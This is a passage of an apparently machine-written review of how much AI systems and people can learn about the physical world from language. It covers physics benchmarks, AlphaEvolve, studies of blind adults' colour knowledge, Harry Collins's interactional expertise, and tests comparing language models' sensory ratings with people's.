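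Physics is a natural next step because its answers are supposed to apply to real things. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, answered 49 correctly at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers first looked wrong, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions.

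The problems include the physical conditions that the agents need. One is to calculate how often hypothetical particles called axions would turn into light inside a solid. The original version specified only a "conventional solid state material". The final version adds a formula for how the material responds to electric fields, a refractive index of 1.5, and values for the axions' speed and how strongly they interact with light. The researchers added numbers so that a program could grade the answers, not to make up for missing instruments. But anyone who wanted the rate for a real block of material would have to look up its properties in a published table or measure them.

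Stating the right conditions in a problem did not always ensure that a system used them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the problems with web search. In one of its errors, it used starting data from a relevant paper it had found instead of the data specified in the problem. It solved the same problem correctly without web access. This is a single error, but a similar one could matter in a bakery, where a system might follow the manufacturer's manual instead of a note that says this oven runs hot on the left.

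Astra failed only one problem, which none of the five agents solved. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues note that the person who set the problem had information the agents lacked, and that the solution relies partly on a play on the question's terms, so little can be concluded from the failure. They kept the problem because researchers do sometimes have to work back from imprecise data to the physics behind it. Most of the other problems involve working from known physics to a number.

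Chandra and colleagues also think physicists are still needed to decide what to calculate. When they asked agents to propose new problems, the agents focused too much on details that a person might find uninteresting. They say this is an impression from experience that they cannot quantify.

### From an exponent to a running time

The matrix multiplication exponent is the same on every computer, but people who multiply matrices care how long it takes on theirs. Suppose the ordinary method takes a × n³ seconds and a new method takes b × n^2.25 seconds. The new method is faster only when n^0.75 is greater than b ÷ a, which means

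n > (b ÷ a)^(4/3).

If b is 1,000 times a, the new method is faster for matrices with more than 10,000 rows. If b is a million times a, it is faster only above 100 million rows, and storing one matrix of that size at eight bytes per number would take 80 petabytes. The exponent doesn't determine a or b, which depend partly on the algorithm and partly on the machine. Maier expects the new result to make no difference to practical computing.

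Even Strassen's method, which is more than fifty years old, has to be timed to find out when it is faster than the ordinary method. *A new metric for evaluating the performance and complexity of computer programs* (2025) found that it was faster only for matrices with more than about 25 million entries, or 5,000 rows, and only for the specific implementation tested. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) describes timing a variant against a standard library on an Apple M2 processor, at 256 sizes from 64 rows to 16,384. According to *MAC Performance and Algorithmic Optimization in Matrix Multiplication Workloads* (2026), many software libraries use a carefully tuned version of the ordinary method instead, because speed depends heavily on how well a program fits the hardware.

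Google's AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly, keeping the versions that score best. A person doesn't have to time the programs. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), the score was a bound on the matrix multiplication exponent. People supplied an existing optimisation program, which AlphaEvolve modified. Each run took about five hours on one graphics processor, but a faster processor would have given the same result sooner.

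*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to speed up a program that performs calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. The program ran on a Google chip, the TPUv5e. AlphaEvolve cut the time for one operation from 4,874 to 3,754 microseconds, mainly by splitting a block of data in two, which happened to trigger special optimisations in the software that translates programs for the chip. According to the paper, such opportunities would be extremely difficult for people to discover by hand.

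In this report's terms, the chip's clock is an instrument. The system got the facts it needed about a physical machine by running programs and timing them, without anyone reporting the results to it, though people had built the chip and connected the system to it. Most of what it learned is general knowledge, since it should apply to other chips of the same model running the same software. Whether one of those chips is overheating this morning is local knowledge, which requires a new reading.

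### Will other fields follow?

OpenAI argued in May that success in mathematics should carry over to biology, engineering and medicine, because the abilities to keep a long argument coherent and connect distant areas of knowledge are useful there too. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests more modestly that progress in mathematics could speed up discoveries in fields that depend on it. On this view, once people have stated a field's problems precisely and found a way to check the answers, AI systems will solve them too. The physics results support this, at least for calculations.

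Formalising a field's general laws, however, leaves out local facts. An AI system could find the best baking schedule for given orders and oven temperatures, and prove that it is the best. If a heating element fails overnight and the system gets no report of it, the bread will be underbaked even though the proof is still correct.

The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski raises a different doubt in *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* (2026). He compares start-ups that claim machines can master intelligence by mastering mathematical reasoning with Enlightenment attempts to formalise human affairs. The Prussian legal code of 1794 had over 17,000 articles and was supposed to cover every possible situation. But it left technical terms undefined, so readers had to consult the older Roman law, and judges had to rely on their own interpretation where the code didn't cover a case. Kucharski concludes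 that mathematics can't determine what people should want or what counts as fair.

His example works better against formal-only systems than against the models of 2026, which were trained on a great deal of legal text and don't need every term defined. The point about goals is harder to answer, because information about what people want still has to come from people.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers call these first results and plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

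If the gap lasts, it is a reason to keep people involved, but not as observers. Much AI research takes place entirely on computers, so those agents probably didn't fail for lack of eyes or hands. Clinical trials have the opposite problem, because they can have a clear result, such as how many patients recovered, but have to take place in the physical world. Kapoor and colleagues discuss trials as a bottleneck that faster drug discovery would not remove, and ask what prevents more testing by computer simulation. Until simulation can predict how a new drug affects the body, trials will need human patients, even if instruments take all the measurements.

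## Studies of people who know things they cannot perceive or do

The mathematical systems of 2026 proved theorems without looking at anything. But a system that can read and cannot see has to rely on people's words to learn what physical things are like. Some people are in a partly similar position. An adult born blind has never seen a colour, and a sociologist may talk with physicists for years without running an experiment. What these people know about colour or physics is evidence of how much can be learned from language.

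### What blind adults know about animals

The philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean the flower's texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested how much blind people know about what animals look like. They compared 20 adults who were born blind with two groups of sighted adults, of 20 and 35. The participants ordered animals by size and by height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also picked which of three animals differed most in shape, and said whether various animals had skin, scales, feathers or fur.

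The groups shared a lot of knowledge. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos. The researchers also compared how often each group put any two animals in the same pile. The correlation between the groups was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but 0.35 for colour (1 would mean that they ranked the pairs identically). Only sighted participants made piles of white, pink or grey animals.

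Perhaps blind people simply remember what sighted people tell them. If so, they should know most about whatever is easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues measured this by asking the sighted participants to label their piles and calculating how often two of the words would match:

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) ÷ [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the total number of words people used for an animal, and nᵢ is the number of times they used word i. If seven people say "white" and three say "pale", D is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) ÷ (10 × 9), or about 0.53. The average D was 0.47 for colour, 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape. Colour was therefore the easiest to put into words, but blind and sighted people agreed on it least.

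Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Most land mammals have fur, and half of the blind participants said that hippos do, while almost all the sighted participants said that hippos have skin. Asked to pick the odd one out of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich by shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, as other fish do, while most sighted participants said skin. Shark scales are too fine to see easily.

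This method works badly for colour because colour depends so little on kind. Polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

Another possible explanation comes from Locke, who thought a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, having felt other shapes, but not its colour. Kim and colleagues say they can't fully rule this out. If it is true, a text-trained model may struggle to learn shapes too, because it has never felt one. A further possibility is that people rarely mention the colours of animals, though they easily could. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this, but Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed large collections of text and argued in a reply that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn typical animal colours.

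### Bananas, stop signs and polar bears

Kim, Bedny and other colleagues published a study of colour itself in 2021. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the study's three experiments, which involved 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people.

In one experiment, blind and sighted participants named a common colour for various objects and judged how likely two objects of the same type were to have the same colour. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to have the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books.

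Another experiment used invented objects. Participants imagined a remote island where people used green gems called Enlies for power and yellow devices called Kanpas to spray chemicals around the home. Blind and sighted participants again made similar judgements about which kinds of object would vary in colour. They must have worked these out from general principles, since they could not have heard about the objects before.

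The researchers also asked why things have the colours they do. In both groups, about half of the explanations for objects like stop signs appealed to convention, and about a quarter to visibility. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* quotes an example from the study in which almost all sighted participants said that polar bears are white to blend in with the snow, while some blind participants said that they are black to absorb heat in the cold. The blind participants' explanation was sensible even though they had the colour wrong. Polar bears do have black skin under their white fur.

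Bedny concluded that "Talking to people conveys in-depth understanding of color better than arbitrary color facts", according to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021). This reverses Locke's view that a blind person could learn the facts about color but not understand it. It also suggests that inference will fail for local facts, such as which side of a particular oven is hotter.

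In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues included a language model in a similar comparison. They asked 19 people who were born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects would have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, having many colours helps one object serve its purpose but is irrelevant or distracting for the other.

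Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. A blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children, and that colours attract children's attention. Individual sighted people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a second sighted group, and blind people's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with those of the same group. GPT-4's estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. Its estimate for scrapbooking tape was far from anyone else's.

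The differences within pairs were a finer test. On these, GPT-4's answers correlated fairly well with those of blind people (0.60) but only weakly with those of sighted people (0.23, which could be due to chance). One would expect this if sighted people partly remember real books and manuals while blind people and GPT-4 rely on language. But explanations are poor evidence of how an answer came about. GPT-4 justified its estimate for manuals by citing "most I've seen", although it had never seen one.

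### A sociologist among physicists

Bedny's participants lacked a sense, but researchers have also looked at people who lack a skill. The best-studied example is the sociologist Harry Collins, partly because he studied himself. From the mid-1990s he spent about a decade among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from events such as collisions between black holes. He went to nearly all of their conferences and talked physics with them over meals, but he could not do their calculations or help build their instruments.

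Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call what he acquired *interactional expertise*, which is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. People who can also do the work have *contributory expertise*. Collins and Evans believe that people usually learn a field's language and practices together, but that an individual can understand the practices through the language alone. They don't claim that talking teaches anyone to do the work. Their strongest claim is that a fluent outsider could, in principle, match a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They call this a bold conjecture and say it may be wrong.

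They give an example of how this fluency can be useful. In 2000, Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project building detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level, so the extra length would make the detectors sensitive enough. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which LIGO would need to get more light into its detectors. Barish said it had not, and agreed that adding it could bring new noise, but he thought this would be a routine engineering problem. Collins had found a gap in the argument by talking, though finding out how noisy the detector would be still required building it.

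To test his fluency, Collins played an *imitation game*, in which judges question people without knowing who they are and try to spot the pretender. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) reports that a physicist set seven technical questions for him and a real gravitational-wave physicist. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell who was who, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

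The game's rules helped him. Collins and Evans report that the rules banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and that someone edited the answers to remove signs of style.

He took a harder version in 2015, after several years of being less involved with the field. Nine people answered eight new questions, and markers gave each answer one to four points without knowing who had written it.

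| Who answered | Average score out of 32 from gravitational-wave physicists | Average score out of 32 from social scientists outside the field |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

Collins did far better than scientists who worked in the same department as the specialists. This is a small test of one person, but it suggests that he had learned something specific to the field, not just how to sound scientific. The right-hand column shows that outsiders could hardly tell the experts from anyone else. People who rate a language model's answers in a field they don't know are in the same position.

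His worst mistake was to say that a future detector should be underground to reduce the effect of wind, which changes the gravitational pull on the mirrors by moving air around. He was so sure that he first thought the physicists had got it wrong. His answer had been correct ten years earlier, but researchers had since found that tiny ripples in the ground matter much more. A language model can give outdated answers with the same confidence, because its training data ends at a certain date.

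It troubled Collins more that he no longer knew who was careful and who was prone to odd ideas, so he couldn't tell how seriously to take what people wrote. In the first days after the detectors picked up a signal in September 2015, he saved emails from 45 people, of whom he roughly knew 20. He gives the example of a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, who claimed to have found evidence of gravitational waves. The paper looked respectable, and an outsider would not learn from it that physicists no longer trusted Weber. When Collins asked around, he found that because of this distrust he was the only person who had read it.

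### Colour-blind people and the case of Madeleine

Collins and Evans also ran imitation games with colour-blind people. Judges could not distinguish them from people who see colours normally, according to the researchers' account in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). The researchers think this is because colour-blind people have spent their whole lives among people who talk about colours. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that judges could identify people who had not been immersed in a group's language, so the game is not simply too easy. Collins and Evans later tested people who had been blind from a very early age, expecting to find where language falls short, and were surprised when they did not.

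These results are compatible with those for bananas because the tests measure different things. A judge in an imitation game asks a few open questions and looks for anything suspicious, so a person could pass without knowing the colour of many animals. Kim and colleagues asked everyone the same detailed questions and counted the differences in their answers.

The games are relevant to Hubert Dreyfus's old argument that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered it with the case of Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She was blind, had been severely disabled from birth, and could not use her hands. She knew books only from hearing them, but she spoke fluently. Lenat concluded that nobody needs an ordinary body to learn a language.

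Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back and a sense of both, and that this was what mattered. Collins found it more interesting that so little of a body was enough. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) argues that a community's language depends on what its members' bodies are like, but that an individual member can learn it without having the same physical abilities. People have a word for chairs because their knees bend in a way that makes chairs useful, but someone who cannot sit down can still learn the word from others.

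Collins nevertheless agreed with Dreyfus that computers could not be intelligent, arguing that they cannot become part of a community and learn its language as people do. Language models have since become fluent largely through training on text, which counts against his argument, at least as a prediction about fluency.

Madeleine had a body, so her case can't settle whether a system without one could understand as much as she did. It is also a single story, and Collins and Evans warn that Sacks was writing for a different purpose. The books Madeleine had listened to had not taught her to use her hands. Sacks reports that she learned later, starting when she reached for a bagel because she was hungry.

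Even if Collins is right, an individual who only talks about a field may still depend on others who practise it. Collins and Evans suggest that the field's language would decay or become distorted without practitioners who keep using it, though they say this needs testing. For an AI system, some of these practitioners might be robots.

The most direct challenge to the idea comes from research by Rodrigo Ribeiro, who found that people who are more deeply involved in practical work tend to understand it better. Collins and Evans reply that such people also hear more of the talk that goes with it. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare people who have heard the same amount of talk but done different amounts of the work.

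### Building a laser from written instructions

Collins's earlier research shows more clearly what words leave out. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a powerful type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had developed. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none of them succeeded by using written sources alone. The successful groups had all been in contact with people who had built a working laser. Talking to a go-between who had not built one did not help, and even contact with a successful group did not guarantee success.

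One reason was that the wire between a capacitor and the upper electrode had to be short, but the early builders didn't know that its length mattered. Scientists who copied the layout of a working laser got the length right without realising it, while those who worked from a circuit diagram could easily make the wire too long.

A similar thing happened with sapphire, a possible material for the mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors. Physicists wanted to know its quality factor, Q, which measures how slowly its vibrations die away. A team in Moscow had reported values of up to about 400 million. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins describes how Western groups failed to match these values for about twenty years, until a group in Glasgow succeeded in 1999 after working with a scientist from the Moscow team.

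The crystal hung from a fine thread, and the measurement depended on details such as the thread's material and how much grease was on it. The Russian scientist sometimes greased a silk thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow group also learned from him how much patience the work took. Without knowing this, a team could not tell whether a low reading meant the sapphire was poor or the team should keep trying.

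Collins called all of this tacit knowledge, but he used the term more broadly than Polanyi's phrase about what people cannot tell. He included information that scientists kept to themselves or didn't think worth mentioning, things that were easier to show than to describe, and knowledge that nobody knew they had, like the length of the wire. Most of this can be written down once someone notices it. For example, "Keep this wire short" is a complete instruction. Collins also suggested that scientists report how difficult a measurement had been.

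The two studies therefore show that the written instructions of the time were not enough, but they don't show that every possible record would be inadequate. They are also case reports, with no comparison group that received better instructions. A system that had read only the published papers would have failed as the laboratories did, however well it understood them. Video of a working laser or of the thread being greased might have helped a great deal.

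### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Blind people also learn about the world through their other senses. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, researchers asked blind and sighted people to express words in silent gestures. Blind people produced gestures less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large to handle, but the groups did not differ for things they could hold. Blind people also know heat, weight and hunger at first hand. A blind person's understanding of what an oven does doesn't show that words alone would have been enough, because the person has felt warm air and eaten bread. Studies of what blind people know about colour are better evidence, because no sense other than sight can detect it.

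Trott argues that the studies count against the claim that someone must see a thing to understand talk about it, but do not show that language models and blind people are alike.

Models also have the advantage of more text. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates that a person takes in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20, a thousand to a hundred thousand times less than a large language model's training data. In so much training data, facts that people rarely mention can still appear often enough for a model to learn them. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives brown as the colour of aardvarks and pink as the colour of axolotls, a kind of salamander. The blind participants' trouble with animal colours may therefore reflect a limit on how much one person can hear and remember rather than on what text contains.

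Collins could talk about physics but not do the calculations, while GPT-6 Astra can do both. Much of the practice of a theoretical field consists of working with symbols, so a system that has only symbols can do much of the work, though building a detector also requires physical work.

A scientist who can't get a laser to work can visit a laboratory that has a working one. A text-only system has to ask someone there or guide a novice through the work, an approach researchers have since tried in randomized trials. Asking is especially unreliable when neither side knows which details matter. Nobody would have thought to tell the system how long the wire was, and it would have had no reason to ask, but a photograph would have shown the length.

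## Tests of what text-trained models know about the physical world

The papers on the TEA laser left out the length of a wire because nobody knew it mattered. People write much more about flowers, bread and thunder. Researchers test how much a language model has learned from this writing by asking it questions that psychologists have already asked people and comparing the answers.

These tests measure general knowledge of what things are like, such as whether people experience bread by smell. A model could match people's answers perfectly without knowing whether a particular loaf is burning. It could also rate kneading as something people do with their hands without being able to knead.

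### Turning ratings into distances

The main method is *representational similarity analysis*, which comes from neuroscience. It measures how closely two sets of ratings agree about which words are similar to each other. Suppose people and a model each rate three words from 0 to 5 for how strongly people experience the thing each word names by taste and by hearing.

| | People: taste | People: hearing | Model: taste | Model: hearing |
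|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Soup | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Thunder | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Each word becomes a point on a graph, with taste on one axis and hearing on the other. The straight-line distance between two points shows how different the words are. In people's ratings, soup and thunder are √(4² + 3²) = 5 apart. The other distances work the same way:

| | People's distance | Rank | Model's distance | Rank |
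|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread and soup | 1.0 | 1 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Soup and thunder | 5.0 | 2 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Bread and thunder | 5.8 | 3 | 5.0 | 3 |

The last step is to correlate the two sets of ranks. Spearman's correlation is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if they are opposite. The ranks here differ by 1, 1 and 0, so the correlation is

1 − 6 × (1² + 1² + 0²) ÷ [3 × (3² − 1)] = 0.5.

The model's correlation is below 1 because it gives soup the same hearing rating as thunder. If it had rated soup 2 for hearing, its ratings would be in the same order as people's. The correlation would then be 1, even though the model would still rate both foods lower for taste than people do, because the method compares the order of the ratings and not their overall level.

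### What 4,442 words showed

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used this method on a large scale in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They took human ratings from two existing collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how good, exciting or easy to imagine the thing named is. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience things through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and by moving five parts of the body. About 4,442 words appear in both.

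The researchers gave the same instructions to four models from 2023: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM and Gemini from Google. The Lancaster questions kept producing the answer that a model has no body and can't experience anything, so the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience".

The models matched people best on the seven non-sensory scales. For the OpenAI models, the correlation between the two sets of distances was about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales and about 0.21 lower on the motor scales. For the Google models, it was between 0.21 and 0.24 lower on both. Only the OpenAI models matched people progressively less well from non-sensory to sensory to motor scales, and the first drop was small.

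People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| | Non-sensory scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Motor scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
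| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement is hardest. People may seldom describe movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body that moves. More writing about movement would help only in the first case, and the ratings can't show which explanation is right.

The Lancaster questions are also an indirect test of what a model knows about the senses. They are about how strongly people experience a flower by smell, not what it smells like. A model could answer correctly without knowing anything about the scent of roses, or incorrectly after reading many good descriptions of it.

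### Did images make the difference?

GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text. Xu and colleagues reasoned that if the images helped, the newer models should improve most on scales related to sight. They measured how closely each scale was related to sight by correlating people's ratings on it with their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy something is to imagine and 0.01 for taste.

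How closely each scale relates to sight explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. This suggests that the newer models did not improve equally on everything. But they differed from the older models in more than their training on images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI and Google disclose too little about training to isolate the cause.

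Making a text-only model larger can bring its sensory ratings closer to people's without any images. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. On the sensory scales, Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 had an average correlation with people's ratings of −0.16 in the version with 8 billion weights and 0.73 in the version with 70 billion. Size could therefore account for much of GPT-4's improvement. The larger Llama did not improve on movement, where its correlation was 0.50, compared with 0.53 for the smaller version.

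A better test is to compare a text-only model with a closely related one that has also trained on images. Chlapanis and colleagues tested two such pairs from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and the text-only model did better overall in both. In the larger pair, its correlation on the sensory scales was 0.81, compared with 0.30 for the model with vision. The paired models may also differ in other parts of their training, so these results don't show that training on images lowered the scores.

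Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, compared models before and after image training on a task that is easy to do by eye. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, in shuffled order, and asked models to count each shape. Models given the finished drawing did well. With only the code, the image-trained models did about as badly as the text-only ones, and their internal states held no more information about the shapes.

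Singh and colleagues then trained a model to produce, from the code alone, the internal states it would have had if it had seen the drawing. It got much better at counting shapes from code. So images can teach a model something useful for text, though the usual way of adding them doesn't achieve this.

Other comparisons have found modest benefits from images. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) found that image-trained models often did better on written questions that depend on what kind of thing something is. The models' knowledge of the categories was about the same, but they used it better. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) describes a small language model whose representations of words started out from pictures. It gained some knowledge of what properties things have, but the advantage disappeared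 when the test included distracting material.

### Rough fruit and half of a 3

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the properties of things with 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people should be able to answer by imagining the situation, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin, or whether frying or steaming fish is louder. In four pairs of related models, the ones with image training scored only 2.32 percentage points higher on average than the ones without it.

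The best model scored 69%, compared with 86% for a group of graduate students. But the gap was entirely in the visual questions:

| | Visual questions | Hearing, touch, taste and smell |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-Max (text only) | 61.1% | 87.9% |
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 39.5% | 77.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could take in images but had never touched, tasted or smelled anything. It did better than people on questions about the senses it lacked but much worse on visual questions, probably because these required a different kind of thinking. Many involve working out what happens to a shape when someone turns, folds or cuts it. For example, when asked which way the opening of the bottom part faces if you cut the number 3 in half horizontally, Claude answered up instead of left. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such questions may need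 more complex inference than comparing the skins of fruits.

The visual scores are therefore weak evidence that text lacks information about how things look. Words can convey everything needed to answer the question about the 3. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), which reports more than 100 controlled training experiments, found that language models get most of their ability to reason about images from reasoning-heavy text, such as code and mathematics. The scores are also a poor guide to what current models can do, because Yang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, and models have since become far better at mathematics.

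Yang and colleagues also checked whether models internally represent a word as closer to its synonym than to its opposite. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, did best, at 72%. Many of the models' mistakes involved words that look alike. "Sugarless", for instance, ended up closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened". This weakness in the models' internal representations doesn't mean that a chatbot would confuse sugarless and sugary drinks if asked.

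### Telling a model to see or hear

In 2021, before chatbots were common, Abdou and colleagues compared language models' internal representations of colour words with CIELAB, a map of colours on which distance reflects how different two colours look. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) reports that the models' arrangement of colours partly matched the map. A model can therefore learn from text that orange is closer to red than to blue. Knowing how colours relate to one another is different from knowing the colour of a particular animal, which people born blind had trouble with.

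Xie and Alanwar cite similar findings for geography and history, where text-trained models represent places and dates with something like coordinates. They add that models keep the boundaries between the categories people use but lose fine distinctions that people make.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a prompt could bring out more of this knowledge. They compared text-only Qwen3 models with DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that DINOv2 represented most similarly to it. They then found the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption. The picture's score was the fraction of those ten captions that belonged to the ten similar pictures, so three matches gave a score of 0.3. The overall score was the average across all 1,024 pictures.

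Before the match was measured, the language model continued each caption for 128 tokens, with or without an instruction to imagine seeing what the caption describes. The instruction raised the match with DINOv2 and lowered the match with a model trained on sounds. An instruction to imagine hearing it had the opposite effects. Larger models matched more closely.

One caption was just the name of a dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without an instruction to imagine seeing it, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the nearest captions included ones about a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, the model described fried rice, an omelette and sauce, and the nearest captions were about filled pancakes and spaghetti.

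Adding ten random visual words to a caption made the match worse, and so did removing the sensory words from what the model had written, so the details had to be right. But the model got these details from what it had learned about the dish in general, so it would probably have described an omelette even if the cook in the photograph had no eggs.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether telling a text-only model to imagine seeing a scene helped it answer yes-or-no questions about images. A separate model with vision wrote captions for the images, and the text-only model answered from the captions. The instruction raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1. The gain was small, but the text-only model answered questions about particular pictures without a person describing them to it.

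*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) showed that the score Wang and colleagues used measures only coarse similarity. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a car may just be some other vehicle, so a text model and a vision model can easily agree. Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with a language model in the same way, but without sensory instructions. When they increased the number of pictures to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, though two vision models continued to agree with each other. With so many pictures, DINOv2 could find cars in the same pose, while the language model found captions about the same model of car.

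Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (November 2026) examined 21 language models in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* and found that caption quality matters when comparing them with a vision model. With detailed captions written by people, language models that scored higher on a general knowledge exam also matched the vision model more closely (correlation 0.66). This was still true when they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics test had no clear relation to the match, which suggests that it reflects knowledge of the world more than general ability. The best match scores between text and vision models were a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

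So a text-trained model learns which kinds of things look alike, and stronger models learn this better. It learns much less about how things of the same kind differ in appearance. For example, it might group baguettes with other long, crusty loaves but be little help in telling two photographs of baguettes apart.

### Whether the question names the sense

Chlapanis and colleagues tested the newest models in any of these studies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models have come out since. Even the studies from October and November 2026 used older models, mostly open ones whose internal states researchers can examine.

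When Chlapanis and colleagues asked for ratings, those three models' answers correlated with people's at between 0.85 and 0.88 on the sensory scales. The weakness that Xu and colleagues found in 2023 therefore seems to have mostly gone, although the two studies used different words and scales. Correlations for movement were still low, at 0.12 to 0.43, but this evidence is weaker because the test had only one movement scale.

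The models did much worse when nobody told them which quality to think about. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked for four things that came to mind for each. The example in the instructions was "hug, friends, joy, sun" for "sympathy". The researchers sorted the answers into things people sense, feelings and inner states, social situations, and mere associations between words, then checked whether models and people used each category for the same nouns. No model's average correlation with people was above 0.38, while the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97.

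The biggest difference was in answers about feelings and other inner states, which made up about 33% of people's answers and 14% of GPT-5.4's. Mere associations made up 26% of people's answers and 45% of GPT-5.4's.

The contrast between the two tasks holds even when the words are the same. On 93 nouns that appeared in both, the models reached 78% of the highest possible correlation when they rated the words but 32% when they listed what came to mind. Asking three of the models to recall personal experiences of the thing made the match worse. Asking them to write what an ordinary person would think of slightly improved it for two of the three.

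Post-training is part of the explanation. A version of Qwen3 without post-training had a correlation of 0.45 with people, compared with 0.36 for the finished model. Developers train models to give good answers, and a good answer need not contain the same mix of associations as a person's.

An unusual association is also not a mistake. The nouns were abstract, and in a second experiment with concrete words, all the models came closer to people's answers but still matched them much less closely than people match each other. If the same tendency affects practical advice, users may be able to correct it simply by asking about the sense that matters. A baker who only asks for a good recipe may get an answer that leaves out how the bread feels, but could ask whether the crust will be hard to bite.

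### Training on people's ratings

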